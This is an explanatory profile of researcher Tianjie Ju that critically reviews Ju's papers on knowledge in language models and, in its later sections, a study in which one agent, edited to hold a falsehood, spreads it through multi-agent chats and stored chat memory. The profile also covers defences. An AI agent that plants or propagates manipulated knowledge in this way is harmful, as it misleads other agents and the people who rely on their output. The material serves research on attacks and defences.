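# Tianjie Ju: research on knowledge in language models and the safety of AI agents

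## Education, advisers and published work

Tianjie Ju is a computer scientist who studies how large language models store and use knowledge, and how false knowledge spreads among AI agents that exchange messages. Ju began a doctorate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2021 and has published on both subjects with co-authors in Shanghai and Singapore. The work matters to the safety of AI agents because developers now often have several agents work on one task. Each agent takes in what the others write, so an error in one can reach the rest. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024), Ju and nine co-authors asked whether an attacker who alters a single agent can spread false knowledge to the others.

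### Models, knowledge and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. A network that does this well enough can also answer questions and hold a conversation. What it learns in training is stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. There are usually billions of them, and a researcher can't look up a fact, such as the capital of France, just by reading them. A good part of Ju's earlier research is about what knowledge the parameters hold and how researchers can find out.

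Knowledge editing changes what a model states about one fact without the expense of retraining the whole model. After an edit, the model might answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France and, if the edit went well, answer all other questions as before. The technique can update facts that have gone out of date, such as who leads a country after an election. It can also put a falsehood into a model, and Ju's later experiments use it for that purpose.

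Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up stored text and gives it to the model before the model answers, without changing the model's parameters. A company can use it to give a model access to its manuals, and an agent can use it to draw on records of its past conversations. The answers are only as reliable as the stored text. A false statement saved from one conversation can reappear weeks later in a conversation with someone else.

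An agent is an LLM that has a role, and sometimes tools such as a web browser, and acts or converses over several steps. In workshop slides about the 2024 study, Zhang (2024), one of Ju's two doctoral advisers, distinguished autonomous agents, which automate tasks and use tools, from communicative agents, which hold personalised and social exchanges. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages to discuss a topic or complete a task. In some systems the agents divide up a job, such as writing software, and in others they simulate a society, with each agent playing a person. Ju names social simulation as a research interest, though the later experiments also cover agents that write programs together.

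### Education and posts

According to Ju's homepage, Ju studied computer science at Xidian University in Xi'an, China, from 2017 to 2021, earning a bachelor of engineering. Ju began a doctorate in Shanghai in 2021, with Gongshen Liu and Zhuosheng Zhang as advisers. From October 2024 to October 2025, Ju was a visiting student at the National University of Singapore's Centre for Trusted Internet and Community, supervised by Mong-Li Lee and Wynne Hsu and mentored by Hao Fei. Ju won China's National Scholarship, a state award for students, at Xidian in 2021 and in Shanghai in 2024.

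Since 2024, Ju has also reviewed papers for most of the field's large conferences: ACL and EMNLP in language processing, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR in machine learning, and CVPR in computer vision. These conferences recruit many of their reviewers from the people who publish in them, so this work is better evidence that Ju is an active author than that Ju has any special distinction.

Public sources list Ju under two different schools of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The title page of the 2024 paper gives the School of Electronic Information and Electrical Engineering, while Ju's homepage gives the School of Computer Science. The likely reason is a reorganisation. On 11 May 2025, the university established its present School of Computer Science by merging seven units, including the Department of Computer Science and Engineering and the School of Cyber Science and Engineering. The older school's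 website lists computer science and cyber security among its departments, so a doctoral student in either would have changed schools in 2025 in name only. Ju's homepage uses the new name for the whole period since 2021, including the four years before the new school existed.

A copy of Ju's homepage from 20 March 2026, in the fifth year of the doctorate, describes Ju as a "PhD student" and gives no graduation date or next employer. Ju may well have graduated since, but as of December 2026 neither the degree nor Ju's current workplace has been confirmed.

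### The advisers

Liu studied Chinese text before moving to AI security. According to an older staff page of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of Information Security Engineering, Liu did a doctorate at the university from 2000 to 2003 on automatically summarising Chinese documents. Liu then worked on filtering spam from blogs and e-mail and on analysing public opinion online, and wrote textbooks on computer viruses. The university's current staff page lists content security first among Liu's research fields, followed by language processing, AI security and malicious software. Liu's projects include a system to deal with online abuse and a joint research centre on AI and security with Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company.

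"Content security" here means finding forbidden or harmful material on the internet, which in China is partly the government's job. In August 2025 Liu and Zhang, but not Ju, were among 14 winners of a first prize from the city of Shanghai for technology that monitors online media. In its announcement, Shanghai Jiao Tong University linked the project to the state's need to govern online content and reported that the technology is used billions of times a day on Ant Group's services. The group had worked for years on this kind of material passing between people, which helps to explain why it would study false and toxic statements passing between agents.

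Zhang is closer to the study of agents as such. On a personal page at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhang lists language processing, LLM reasoning, LLM agents and LLM safety as research interests, and describes close work with Liu at the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Security. One joint product is R-Judge, a 2024 benchmark of 569 records of agents at work, which tests whether a model can recognise the safety risks in what an agent has done. GPT-4o, then the best of 11 models, scored 74.42%, and none of the others did significantly better than chance. (Ju's homepage calls Zhang an associate professor. Zhang's own page, in a copy from November 2026, has "tenure-track assistant professor", and is the better authority.)

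Liu was probably Ju's only supervisor at first. Liu has been a co-author since Ju's first Shanghai paper and is listed last on every paper Ju has led, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher in this field. Zhang received a doctorate in 2023, two years after Ju began one, and first co-authored a paper with Ju in February 2024.

Ju mostly continued earlier research during the year in Singapore. *Investigating the Robustness of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Knowledge Conflicts*, a poster by Ju, Wang and colleagues from the visit, lists both universities as Ju's affiliations. It presents its study of disagreement among programming agents as the next step after the finding that group chats between agents are prone to misinformation. Lee, Hsu and Fei co-authored all four papers that Ju led in 2025.

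### The publication record

dblp, a free online index of computer-science publications, listed 18 conference papers and 23 preprints under Ju's name on 28 February 2026. A preprint is a paper that its authors put online themselves, before peer review or without it. The total of 41 overstates the output, because eight of the preprints appear to be versions of the conference papers, in one case under a different title. That leaves about 33 separate works. Ju is first author, usually the person who did most of the work, on nine of them.

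| Year | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | IJCNN | Selecting text examples when few are available |
| 2023 | ACL Findings | Whether a continuous prompt, a learned list of numbers that steers a model, amounts to a combination of ordinary prompts |
| 2024 | COLING | How the layers of an LLM encode knowledge from its input |
| 2024 | ACL | Shortcuts that models take in multi-step factual questions, and their effect on knowledge editing |
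| 2024 | Preprint | Spread of manipulated knowledge between agents |
| 2025 | ICML | Private details that models memorise from images by accident |
| 2025 | Preprint | Knowledge conflicts in multi-agent systems |
| 2025 | Preprint | Finding and editing the personality in a model's responses |
| 2025 | Preprint | Psychological persuasion between models |

ACL and ICML are among the most selective venues in their fields. "Findings" is a companion volume for papers that ACL reviewers judged sound but did not select for the main conference. IJCNN is a broad conference on neural networks.

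All five of the conference papers that Ju led concern text selection, prompts, stored knowledge or privacy. The papers on groups of agents, which bear most directly on safety, were all still preprints in dblp's list at the end of February 2026. Zhang's slides at an ACL workshop included the 2024 study, and a second preprint of *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* adds two defences. But the agent papers have had less outside checking than the editing paper, so readers have to look harder at their experiments.

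Ju's first listed publication, from 2021, is about how to sort encrypted network traffic by type without being able to read its contents. Ju was the second of five authors and graduated from Xidian that year. After moving to Shanghai, Ju began working on text, and in 2023 co-authored two papers on hiding secret messages in machine-written or machine-translated sentences. Ju's first paper on the inner workings of language models, the one on continuous prompts, came out the same year.

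Three preprints from February 2024, two with Ju as first author, dealt with stored knowledge and how to edit it. The study of false knowledge among agents followed in July. The two topics are more closely related than the titles suggest, because testing how a group copes with a falsehood requires one agent that treats it as an ordinary fact, and knowledge editing can produce such an agent. Most of Ju's papers since then have dealt with agents.

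A few of Ju's papers are on other subjects. Ju co-authored two papers on medical images whose first author, Yubin Zheng, also worked on three of the conference papers that Ju led. Ju also contributed to a system of agents for psychological support and to a large benchmark for models that handle images, sound and video as well as text.

### Co-authors and shared security work

Four co-authors recur in Ju's work, and Liu's dblp entry shows what most of them work on without Ju. Pengzhou Cheng, who shares nine works with Ju, started by studying how to detect intruders in the internal networks of cars. Cheng later led a long review of backdoors in language models, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a certain signal appears, and has since turned to agents that operate phones. Zongru Wu shares eight works with Ju, all of them also with Cheng. Wu's own papers lean towards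 defence, with methods for filtering poisoned examples out of training data and for getting a clean model from a poisoned dataset.

Haodong Zhao has worked mainly on federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data, and on watermarks that let an owner identify a model. Zhao's recent work is closer to Ju's, and includes a 2025 preprint, led by Zhao and co-authored by Ju, on how a model's reasoning affects persuasion between agents. Xinbei Ma has written only three papers with Ju, but one is directly relevant to the experiments with agents. That paper, from EMNLP 2024, has Ma as first author and Ju as second, and examines whether edits to a model's knowledge persist under varied questioning. Both Ma and Zhao worked on the 2024 study of spreading knowledge, as did researchers at Baichuan, a Chinese developer of language models.

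Much of the work Ju has co-authored but not led is security research, particularly on hidden triggers in language models and on agents that operate phone and computer screens. The papers on agents cover both their weaknesses and ways to make them more dependable. The only 2026 entry in dblp's February list is HoneyTrap, a defence in which several agents work together to lure people who attack a language model into a decoy. Siyuan Li is the first author and Ju is the sixth of eight.

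## Studies of what language models store

In papers on single models, Ju studies where a model holds a piece of information and whether researchers can change it without disturbing the rest. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest, but Ju's later papers still use the methods.

### Continuous prompts

A language model looks up each word or piece of a word in a table, which gives a list of numbers for it. In BERT, the early Google model that Ju worked with, the table has 30,522 entries of 768 numbers each. An ordinary prompt can only use entries from the table, but a continuous prompt, which *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) defines as "an array of real numbers", can use any numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well, and they need not match any word. Continuous prompts often work better than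 written ones, but people can't read them.

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi and colleagues showed that interpreting a continuous prompt by finding the nearest word to each of its lists of numbers can be badly misleading. They found prompts that solved one task while the nearest words spelled out arbitrary text, even the definition of a contradictory task. These prompts performed within 2% of the best continuous prompts of the same size, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

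Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, proposed reading each list of numbers in a continuous prompt as a weighted mix of many words. One part of a prompt for judging film reviews came out as 0.33 of "quality", 0.28 of "drama", 0.25 of "dark" and smaller amounts of other words. Their formal claim, the Combination Hypothesis, is that some mix of words always lies at least as close to the continuous prompt as the single nearest word does. This is trivially true, because a mix with all its weight on the nearest word meets the condition. With 30,522 words and only 768 numbers to match, infinitely many mixes usually match exactly, and there is no mathematical reason to treat any of them as the prompt's meaning.

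The method therefore also requires that words with large weights, when used alone as the prompt, lead the model to answer much as it does with the continuous prompt. Ju and colleagues searched for weights that balanced both requirements, using the 1,500 most frequent words in each task's data.

They tested the mixes on two sets of film reviews, a set of Amazon reviews and a set of news stories, with 100 training examples per category. Replacing the continuous prompt with a mix lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 75.2% on the shorter film reviews and from 86.5% to 74.2% on the news stories. Replacing it with the nearest words lowered accuracy to about 50% and 56%, respectively. The mixes were only 4% to 11% closer to the continuous prompts than the nearest words were, by average squared distance, so most of their advantage probably comes from the second requirement, which selects words for their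 effect on the task.

Ju and colleagues also trained mixes from scratch. These roughly matched or beat continuous prompts when there were few examples, but scored 3 to 6 points lower on the full datasets. The abstract's claim that one can "always find" a mix that performs well is somewhat overstated.

The mixes were more useful for suggesting weaknesses to test. The words for film reviews included "taste" and "something", which suggested that the prompt made the model respond to praise or complaint about anything. So Ju and colleagues added "The food tastes delicious" to bad reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable" to good ones. Accuracy for the prompt trained on the full dataset fell from 86.9% to 2.5%. This is a serious weakness in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence for this interpretation of the prompt, because all three sentences they tried contained words from the mixes. A contradictory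 ending without those words might have lowered accuracy as much.

*Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification* (2024) objects that the top five words are only a list that does not combine coherently and is cluttered with stop words (common words with little content). It also reports that a larger vocabulary does not improve performance. Its own method still breaks a continuous prompt into weighted parts, but the parts are broader concepts, and accuracy is comparable to the original prompts'. *Continuous Prompt Generation from Linear Combination of Discrete Prompt Embeddings* (2023) had tried the reverse, building continuous prompts from handwritten ones.

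The *Prompt Waywardness* result stands, because Ju's paper doesn't show that the words nearest to a continuous prompt reliably reveal its meaning. The paper does support a weaker version of Ju's claim, that a mix of words can replace a continuous prompt with some loss of accuracy and can suggest what to test. The mix is an approximation, as Ju and colleagues themselves say, and not a translation of the prompt. They tested it on only one kind of continuous prompt, and only on BERT and the closely related RoBERTa.

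### Where a model holds what it has just read

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes on lists of numbers called activations. Researchers probe a model by training a small classifier on the activations from one layer to predict something about the input. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form the classifier can use, though the model itself may not use it.

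Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, used probing to trace knowledge supplied in the input. They chose 50 well-known facts and had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting each fact and 100 supporting a false alternative. For example, some passages described Mike Flanagan as a film director and others as a graphic designer. They gave Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, one passage followed by the question "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?" The classifier used only the activations from the words of the question. Because the question was the same for both kinds of passage, the classifier could tell them apart only if information from the passage had reached those activations.

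The models' answers usually followed the passage. When the passage was false, the versions trained for conversation gave the true answer only 5% to 15% of the time, even though they could normally recall these facts.

To score each layer, Ju and colleagues measured how far its activations reduce the classifier's uncertainty:

I(R → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here Y stands for the kind of passage and R for the activations. H(Y) is the best classifier's uncertainty about Y with no input, and H(Y | R) is its uncertainty when given the activations. The score is in bits, so a score of 1 is enough information to choose between two equally likely options, and a score of 2 is enough to choose among four. A negative score means the classifier did worse on new examples than it would have with no input.

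Scores rose from the lower layers to the upper ones. In the lower layers, the information was mainly at the words that name the subject and the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation". In the upper layers, it spread to other words, including the "Answer:" that precedes the model's response. In the largest model, the scores rose more slowly and dipped in the last few layers.

In a second experiment, the password to "the president's laptop" was one of four random strings, so no model could have learned it in training. Without irrelevant passages, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 1.08 bits in layers 35 to 39 and peaked at 1.87 bits in layers 50 to 54. When Ju and colleagues added two irrelevant passages after the one with the password, the score in layers 35 to 39 fell to −0.27 bits.

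The numbers fit a delay better than the gradual forgetting in the middle layers that Ju and colleagues describe. By layers 45 to 49 the score was back between 1.50 and 1.89, however many irrelevant passages there were, and the model still answered almost every question correctly. The password must have been in the middle layers too, perhaps at other words or in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. The experiment also used only one question and one family of models.

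### Edited facts that do not carry through

A multi-hop question takes several facts to answer. To work out which continent will host the next Olympic Games, a model needs the host country and that country's continent. Suppose it has learned that the host is Japan, and a researcher edits the model to make the host France. The model now answers "France" when asked for the host country and "Europe" when asked where France is, but it may still answer "Asia" when asked which continent will host the Games. Its training text may have mentioned the Games and Asia together so often that it learned a direct link between them, which the edit did not change. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) call such a link a factual shortcut in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*.

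Ju and colleagues took 3,000 chains of two to four facts and counted how often the first and last items in each chain appear together in Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together over 35,000 times, so a model could link the two names and give the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive without working out who that is.

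Ju and colleagues then looked for the neurons, the small units inside a network, that contributed most to each answer in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. If the model worked through a chain, the multi-hop question should depend on many of the same neurons as the separate questions. When the model answered directly, the overlap was 2.9% for pairs that often occur together and 3.4% for rarer ones. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 3.5% and 3.6%. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are too small to be strong evidence for it.

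The editing experiments are better evidence. Ju and colleagues applied three editing methods, MEND, ROME and MEMIT, to GPT-J and to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. They counted a shortcut failure when the model got every single-step question right after the edit but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. Depending on the model and method, 15% to 24% of the edited items had at least one such failure. The abstract attributes about 20% "of the failures" to shortcuts, but the paper's table gives shares of all edited items. Other problems were more common. Between 39% and 58% of items produced some new wrong answer, and in 25% to 44% the edit had not even worked on the single facts. (One item could fail in more than one way.)

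The model could also give an old answer without using a shortcut. The edit might change its reply to "Which country is the host?" but not what it recalls about the host partway through a longer question, so it would still reach the old answer through Japan. There is some support for the shortcut explanation, since the questions that failed in all three wordings tended to be those whose first and last terms appear together most often.

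To remove the shortcuts, Ju and colleagues zeroed the neurons behind the multi-hop answers for pairs that appear together more than ten times.

| Model and editing method | Items with a shortcut failure, before and after removal | Items with at least one correct answer, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.83% → 25.35% | 29.15% → 29.62% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.80% → 17.52% | 13.67% → 15.77% |
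| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.92% → 22.13% | 12.53% → 14.05% |
| LLaMA 2, MEND | 31.06% → 21.47% | 24.97% → 23.75% |
| LLaMA 2, ROME | 32.10% → 25.36% | 17.66% → 19.18% |
| LLaMA 2, MEMIT | 29.34% → 22.12% | 17.46% → 20.13% |

LLaMA 2 gave the old answers clearly less often, but correct answers rose by less than 3 points, and with MEND they fell. Ju and colleagues consider it impractical to repeat the procedure for every fact and argue that the problem has to be fixed in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

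Ju's EMNLP 2024 paper with Ma, *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, also examines how well edits hold up. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) later found, in *MEMIT-Merge*, that the editing method MEMIT becomes much less effective when one batch contains several edits about the same subject. An edited model may therefore state a planted fact when asked for it and then contradict it, which matters for the experiments in which Ju uses editing to plant falsehoods in agents.

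### Private details in training images

Companies often fine-tune models, training them further on data for a particular task. That data can include private details unrelated to the task, such as a name in the corner of a screenshot. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that handle both images and text retain such details.

The researchers suspected that a model might learn random usernames in its training data because it adjusts its parameters after each small batch of examples. A random username has no connection with the right answers over the whole dataset, but within one batch it may happen to appear mostly beside one kind of answer. The model can then adjust its parameters as if the name were a clue.

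To test this, Ju and colleagues had GPT-4 invent ten users, each with a name and an ID number. They printed the details of five users on half of the images in a fine-tuning set and left out the other five. After fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL to answer questions about the images, they showed the models new images with only a username on each. They then used a probe to predict from the models' activations whether the name was one of the five from training.

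For Qwen-VL, the probe was right 85.5% of the time before the model had trained on any of the names, and over 90% afterwards. Accuracy was high before training because the name is visible in the image and there are only ten names to learn, so the evidence for memorisation is the gain of about five points.

The probe also scored over 90% when the question was about the ID number, which no longer appeared in the image. Ju and colleagues conclude that the model had linked names to numbers. The test does not show this, because the probe only had to sort familiar users from unfamiliar ones, which it could do from the visible name alone. When Ju and colleagues asked the model for the number directly, its accuracy was 0%.

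They recommend larger batches as a defence, based on a comparison of the parameter updates from the same batch with and without usernames. On one dataset, the similarity between the updates, where 100 means the same direction, rose from 78.4 with one image per batch to 84.6 with eight. But averaging over more images would dilute the effect of almost any change to the images, so this doesn't show that larger batches prevent memorisation. The test conditions were also far from ordinary, because each invented user appeared on about a tenth of the training images, while a real person's details might appear once.

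In the study, Ju and colleagues found a faint trace of familiar names but no way to extract private data, and they accept that existing attacks could not recover it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which cites the study, uses planted secrets to examine how masked context controls what a model memorises during fine-tuning.

### Changing the personality of a response

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, used probes to change a model as well as to study it. They instructed 11 open models to answer questions in a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable manner and trained a probe on each layer to recognise which one. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in the middle and upper layers, but they may only have detected the instruction, which was in the prompt.

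A probe of this kind draws a boundary between one trait and the others. For every word that the model generates, the editing method pushes each layer's activations across the boundary towards the desired trait. Ju and colleagues tested the method with prompts that asked for a different trait. On the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it produced the desired trait in 66.73% of responses on average, compared with 10.87% and 13.69% for two existing methods. Its success rate ranged from 3.33% for turning neurotic responses agreeable to 100% for the easiest change. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points, but responses took about three times as long to generate.

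The paper was still a preprint in February 2026, according to dblp, and the April 2025 copy is marked "Working in Progress". Others have since worked on the same problem. Handa, Wu and colleagues compared examples in the prompt, light retraining and direct changes to activations using the same evaluation in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues report that most existing methods alter a large number of neurons and significantly reduce a model's performance, and they question whether all of those neurons are related to personality.

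## The 2024 experiment on false knowledge spreading between agents

A language model edited to contain a false claim will often state it as an ordinary fact. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju and colleagues put one such model in a group chat with unedited models and measured how often the others adopted the claim.

Ju and colleagues posted the preprint on 10 July 2024 and revised it on 23 July. The revision still carried the note "working in progress". In 2026, the journal *Science China Information Sciences* published a version with Yi Hua as an additional author, according to the reference list of *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026).

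### One altered agent on an honest platform

Ju and colleagues consider a threat to platforms that host agents from many outside developers, giving Microsoft's Azure Bot Service as an example. The platform writes every agent's instructions, so a malicious developer can't tell an agent to lie but can alter its model before it joins. The agent then behaves normally on every subject but one, where it states a falsehood and invents evidence for it. In the paper's example, one specialist in a team of medical agents has been given false medical knowledge, which leads the team to write a faulty diagnostic report.

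Earlier in 2024, Gu and colleagues found that one doctored image in a single agent's memory could infect a whole group through one-to-one conversations. Ju and colleagues studied group chats instead and put false knowledge in the model's parameters.

The threat they describe is realistic for platforms that let developers bring their own models. But many developers rent a model from a large company and write only the prompts. They usually can't edit the model's parameters, and they could mislead other agents more easily by putting the falsehood in the prompt.

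### How the chats worked

Ju and colleagues took 1,000 facts each from CounterFact and zsRE, two datasets for testing knowledge editing. Each fact had a true answer and a false one. For the sport Kenny Lofton played, for example, the true answer is baseball and the false one is football. They also had GPT-4 write a "toxic" false answer for each fact, meant to be insulting or harmful. For Lofton, it wrote "beggar".

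Each chat had five agents running on the same model, with randomly chosen names, personalities, speaking styles and hobbies. Ju and colleagues edited one fact in one agent and made that agent more inclined to offer evidence. This edited agent is called the "injected agent" in the paper. The platform prompted all five to discuss the edited fact. They took turns for three rounds, with the edited agent speaking first, and every agent saw every message.

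The main measure is the acceptance rate, which the paper calls "acc (new)":

acceptance rate = questions answered with the planted falsehood ÷ all questions

The published figure for the benign agents is an average over all four. The models were Vicuna 1.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma (7 billion) and LLaMA 3 (8 billion), all open and small even by 2024 standards.

The set topic makes it easier for the falsehood to spread. Agents doing practical work together might never discuss the one fact that an attacker had changed.

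### Repeating what the prompt contains

Before running any chats, Ju and colleagues tested how easily a single model would adopt a false answer. They asked each question with no hint, then after stating the false answer, and then after stating it with evidence the model itself had invented. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer on CounterFact.

| Model | No hint | False answer stated | False answer with invented evidence |
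|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1.5% | 47.7% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA 3 | 1.4% | 75.7% | 90.6% |
| Gemma | 1.0% | 96.0% | 96.7% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to persuade with evidence. This was true of Vicuna, but Gemma hardly needed any. On zsRE, LLaMA 3 gave the false answer slightly less often with evidence it wrote itself (85.9%) than without any (87.4%). GPT-4's evidence worked a little better than the models' own in most of these tests.

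A model's acceptance of a falsehood doesn't necessarily show that the falsehood displaced its knowledge. A model that reads a statement and then a question about it tends to answer from the statement, as LLaMA 2 did in Ju's earlier probing study. The models also often lacked the relevant knowledge. With no hint, Vicuna correctly answered only 50.5% of the CounterFact questions and 22.6% of the zsRE questions, and Gemma correctly answered 32.9% and 13.2%. A model that can't name the sport Kenny Lofton played has no grounds for rejecting the claim that he played football. Ju and colleagues don't report separate acceptance rates for the facts that each model knew, which would better test whether a falsehood can displace knowledge.

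### Results in the group

After three rounds of chat, the benign agents gave the planted answer to between 38% and 51% of the CounterFact questions, compared with almost none when they had not chatted. Their acceptance of the falsehoods rose from round to round.

| Acceptance rate after the chat | Vicuna | LLaMA 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited agent, CounterFact | 62.70% | 79.50% | 61.70% |
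| Benign agents, CounterFact | 42.25% | 38.43% | 50.85% |
| Benign agents, CounterFact, reworded question | 26.65% | 31.78% | 28.68% |
| Benign agents, CounterFact, no persuasion step | 23.13% | 36.00% | 47.28% |
| Benign agents, zsRE | 43.28% | 22.15% | 40.33% |
| Benign agents, toxic CounterFact | 15.33% | 15.18% | 17.98% |
| Benign agents, toxic zsRE | 10.68% | 9.78% | 11.03% |

These rates are far below those in the single-model test, partly because the edited agent did not always stick to the planted answer. The edited Vicuna agent gave that answer 98.6% of the time when alone but only 62.7% after the chat. This fits other evidence that edits can fail when the context changes.

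Rewording the question also lowered acceptance on CounterFact, by almost half for Gemma. Some benign agents had apparently picked up a phrase from the chat but did not apply it when the same question was worded differently. On zsRE, rewording made little difference.

The step that made the edited agent more inclined to offer evidence is one of the paper's main contributions, but it had a clear effect only on Vicuna. It added 19 points on CounterFact and 14 on zsRE for Vicuna, compared with 2 to 4 points on either dataset for LLaMA 3 and Gemma. With 1,000 questions, a gap that small could be chance, and Ju and colleagues give no margins of error for these results. The step may have done little for Gemma because that model already repeated almost anything it read in the single-model test. On the toxic version of zsRE, the step slightly lowered acceptance for both Vicuna and Gemma.

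Ju and colleagues attribute the lower rates for toxic falsehoods to the models' safety training. Their results suggest that most of the drop occurred in the edited agent, which gave the toxic answer only 25% to 37% of the time after the chat. Once the edited agent had adopted a toxic falsehood, the benign agents took it up nearly as readily as an ordinary one. Benign Vicuna agents gave the planted answer 67% as often as the edited agent did for ordinary falsehoods and 62% as often for toxic ones. The figures were 82% and 73% for Gemma, and 48% and 41% for LLaMA 3.

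The toxic answers are also a poor test of toxicity. In one, Mollweide's formula is named after a "street sweeper", and in another, the owner of Rivals.com is "dumpster diving". A model might reject these because they make no sense. The toxic answer for the language of the Philippines is Tagalog, which is neither toxic nor clearly false.

"Flooding" is too strong a word for the live chats, because they don't show that misled agents spread the false knowledge to others. Every benign agent read the edited agent's messages directly, so the results can't separate the edited agent's influence from that of the agents it had already misled. A direct test would put a misled benign agent in a new chat without the edited agent.

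### Group size and speaking order

Ju and colleagues varied the size of the group, using Vicuna and CounterFact. Benign agents accepted the false knowledge 45.8% of the time with two agents in the chat, 41.2% with three, 42.25% with five and 28.75% with ten. They conclude that small communities are more vulnerable. Each benign agent was more likely to be misled in a small group, but larger groups had more misled agents in total, on average about 1.7 of the four benign agents in a group of five and 2.6 of the nine in a group of ten. The edited agent's own rate also fell, from 66.5% in the smallest group to 51.1% in the largest, so resistance by the benign agents may not explain all of the decline.

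Ju and colleagues also varied when the edited agent spoke. Acceptance of the falsehood was higher when that agent spoke first than when it spoke last for Vicuna (42.25% against 31.15%) and Gemma (50.85% against 21.93%), but lower for LLaMA 3 (38.43% against 49.48%). They nonetheless report that speaking first spreads the falsehood better, because the opening message sets the direction of the discussion. A random order gave the highest acceptance for all three models, up to 56.60% for LLaMA 3. They suggest that a changing order keeps the benign agents from settling into scepticism towards one speaker, but they did not test this.

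### Whether the alteration would show

This kind of attack is more dangerous if the altered agent looks normal, so Ju and colleagues tested the models on MMLU before and after the changes, averaging over five edits from each dataset. Scores barely changed. LLaMA 3 scored 66.59% before and between 66.57% and 66.59% after both steps, and Vicuna stayed at about 48.5%.

Gemma also kept its score of 13.71%, but guessing would earn about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. A result so far below chance probably means that the scoring missed many of Gemma's answers, for instance because they were in the wrong format, so it is not evidence that the edited Gemma kept its abilities.

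For the other two models, the exam shows that a platform could not find the altered agent with a general knowledge test, which is unsurprising when the edit concerns one fact. Nobody checked whether people or other software could spot the agent from how it talked, but an agent that keeps producing evidence for an odd claim might well stand out.

The chats also made Gemma's benign agents less accurate on related facts that should not have changed. They answered 32.1% of these questions correctly without a chat and 20% after one. For LLaMA 3, accuracy on the same measure rose from 37.4% to 54.4%. Ju and colleagues describe the effect on neighbouring knowledge as limited, which fits the results for Vicuna better than those for Gemma or LLaMA 3.

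### Falsehoods in stored conversations

Ju and colleagues also tested whether a falsehood would survive in agents' chat records. They split each chat into 15 pieces, one for each agent's turn in each round, and stored the pieces. They then asked benign agents the questions again, with no chat in progress, and let the agents retrieve the most relevant pieces.

When the agents retrieved ten pieces, they gave the false CounterFact answer 40.5% of the time for Vicuna, 40.4% for LLaMA 3 and 50.7% for Gemma, almost the same rates as right after the chat. When they retrieved only one piece, the rates were 27% to 40%. Toxic falsehoods persisted less often, at 3.8% for Vicuna and about 17% and 21% for the other two on the same dataset.

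This is the paper's most worrying result for anyone who runs such a system, because removing the malicious agent would not remove its influence. It is also the closest the study comes to a second step of spread, since the stored pieces include statements from benign agents.

Ju and colleagues describe their method inconsistently, however. In one place they say that they stored 800 chats and used 200 for testing, and in another that they stored all 1,000. If the relevant chat was not stored, there was nothing to retrieve. The reported percentages don't resolve the inconsistency, because a test with 200 questions can only give results in steps of half a percentage point, and the figures for LLaMA 3 and Gemma don't fit those steps.

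### Defences

Ju and colleagues end the July 2024 version with two proposals, neither of which they test there. One is a "guardian" agent that watches the conversation, checks claims with a fact-checking tool or a trusted database, and corrects errors. The other is to write prompts that tell agents to compare new claims with established facts and weigh the credibility of the source.

The abstract of a later version of *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* reports new tests of prompts that encourage agents to verify what they share, and of supervisory agents that oversee the chat. Both "significantly reduce" the spread, according to the abstract, which gives no figures. Even simple measures could plausibly help, given how readily these models repeated a bare statement. But a supervisor running on the same model has no more knowledge than the agents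 it supervises, and Vicuna could answer only about half of the CounterFact questions. The supervisor would need an outside source to check facts missing from the model's knowledge. A fair test would also count how often the defence makes agents reject true statements.

*INFA-Guard* (2026), by other researchers, compared defences for groups of agents running on larger models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, an open model about thirty times the size of Ju's. The attackers used false entries in memory and also misleading prompts, which Ju's threat model rules out. The table gives the attack success rate per agent for GPT-4o-mini, with two existing defences.

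| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | AgentSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 55.6% |
| Misleading prompts, MMLU questions | 41.0% | 17.5% | 35.4% |
| Misleading prompts, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 31.3% |
| False entries in memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

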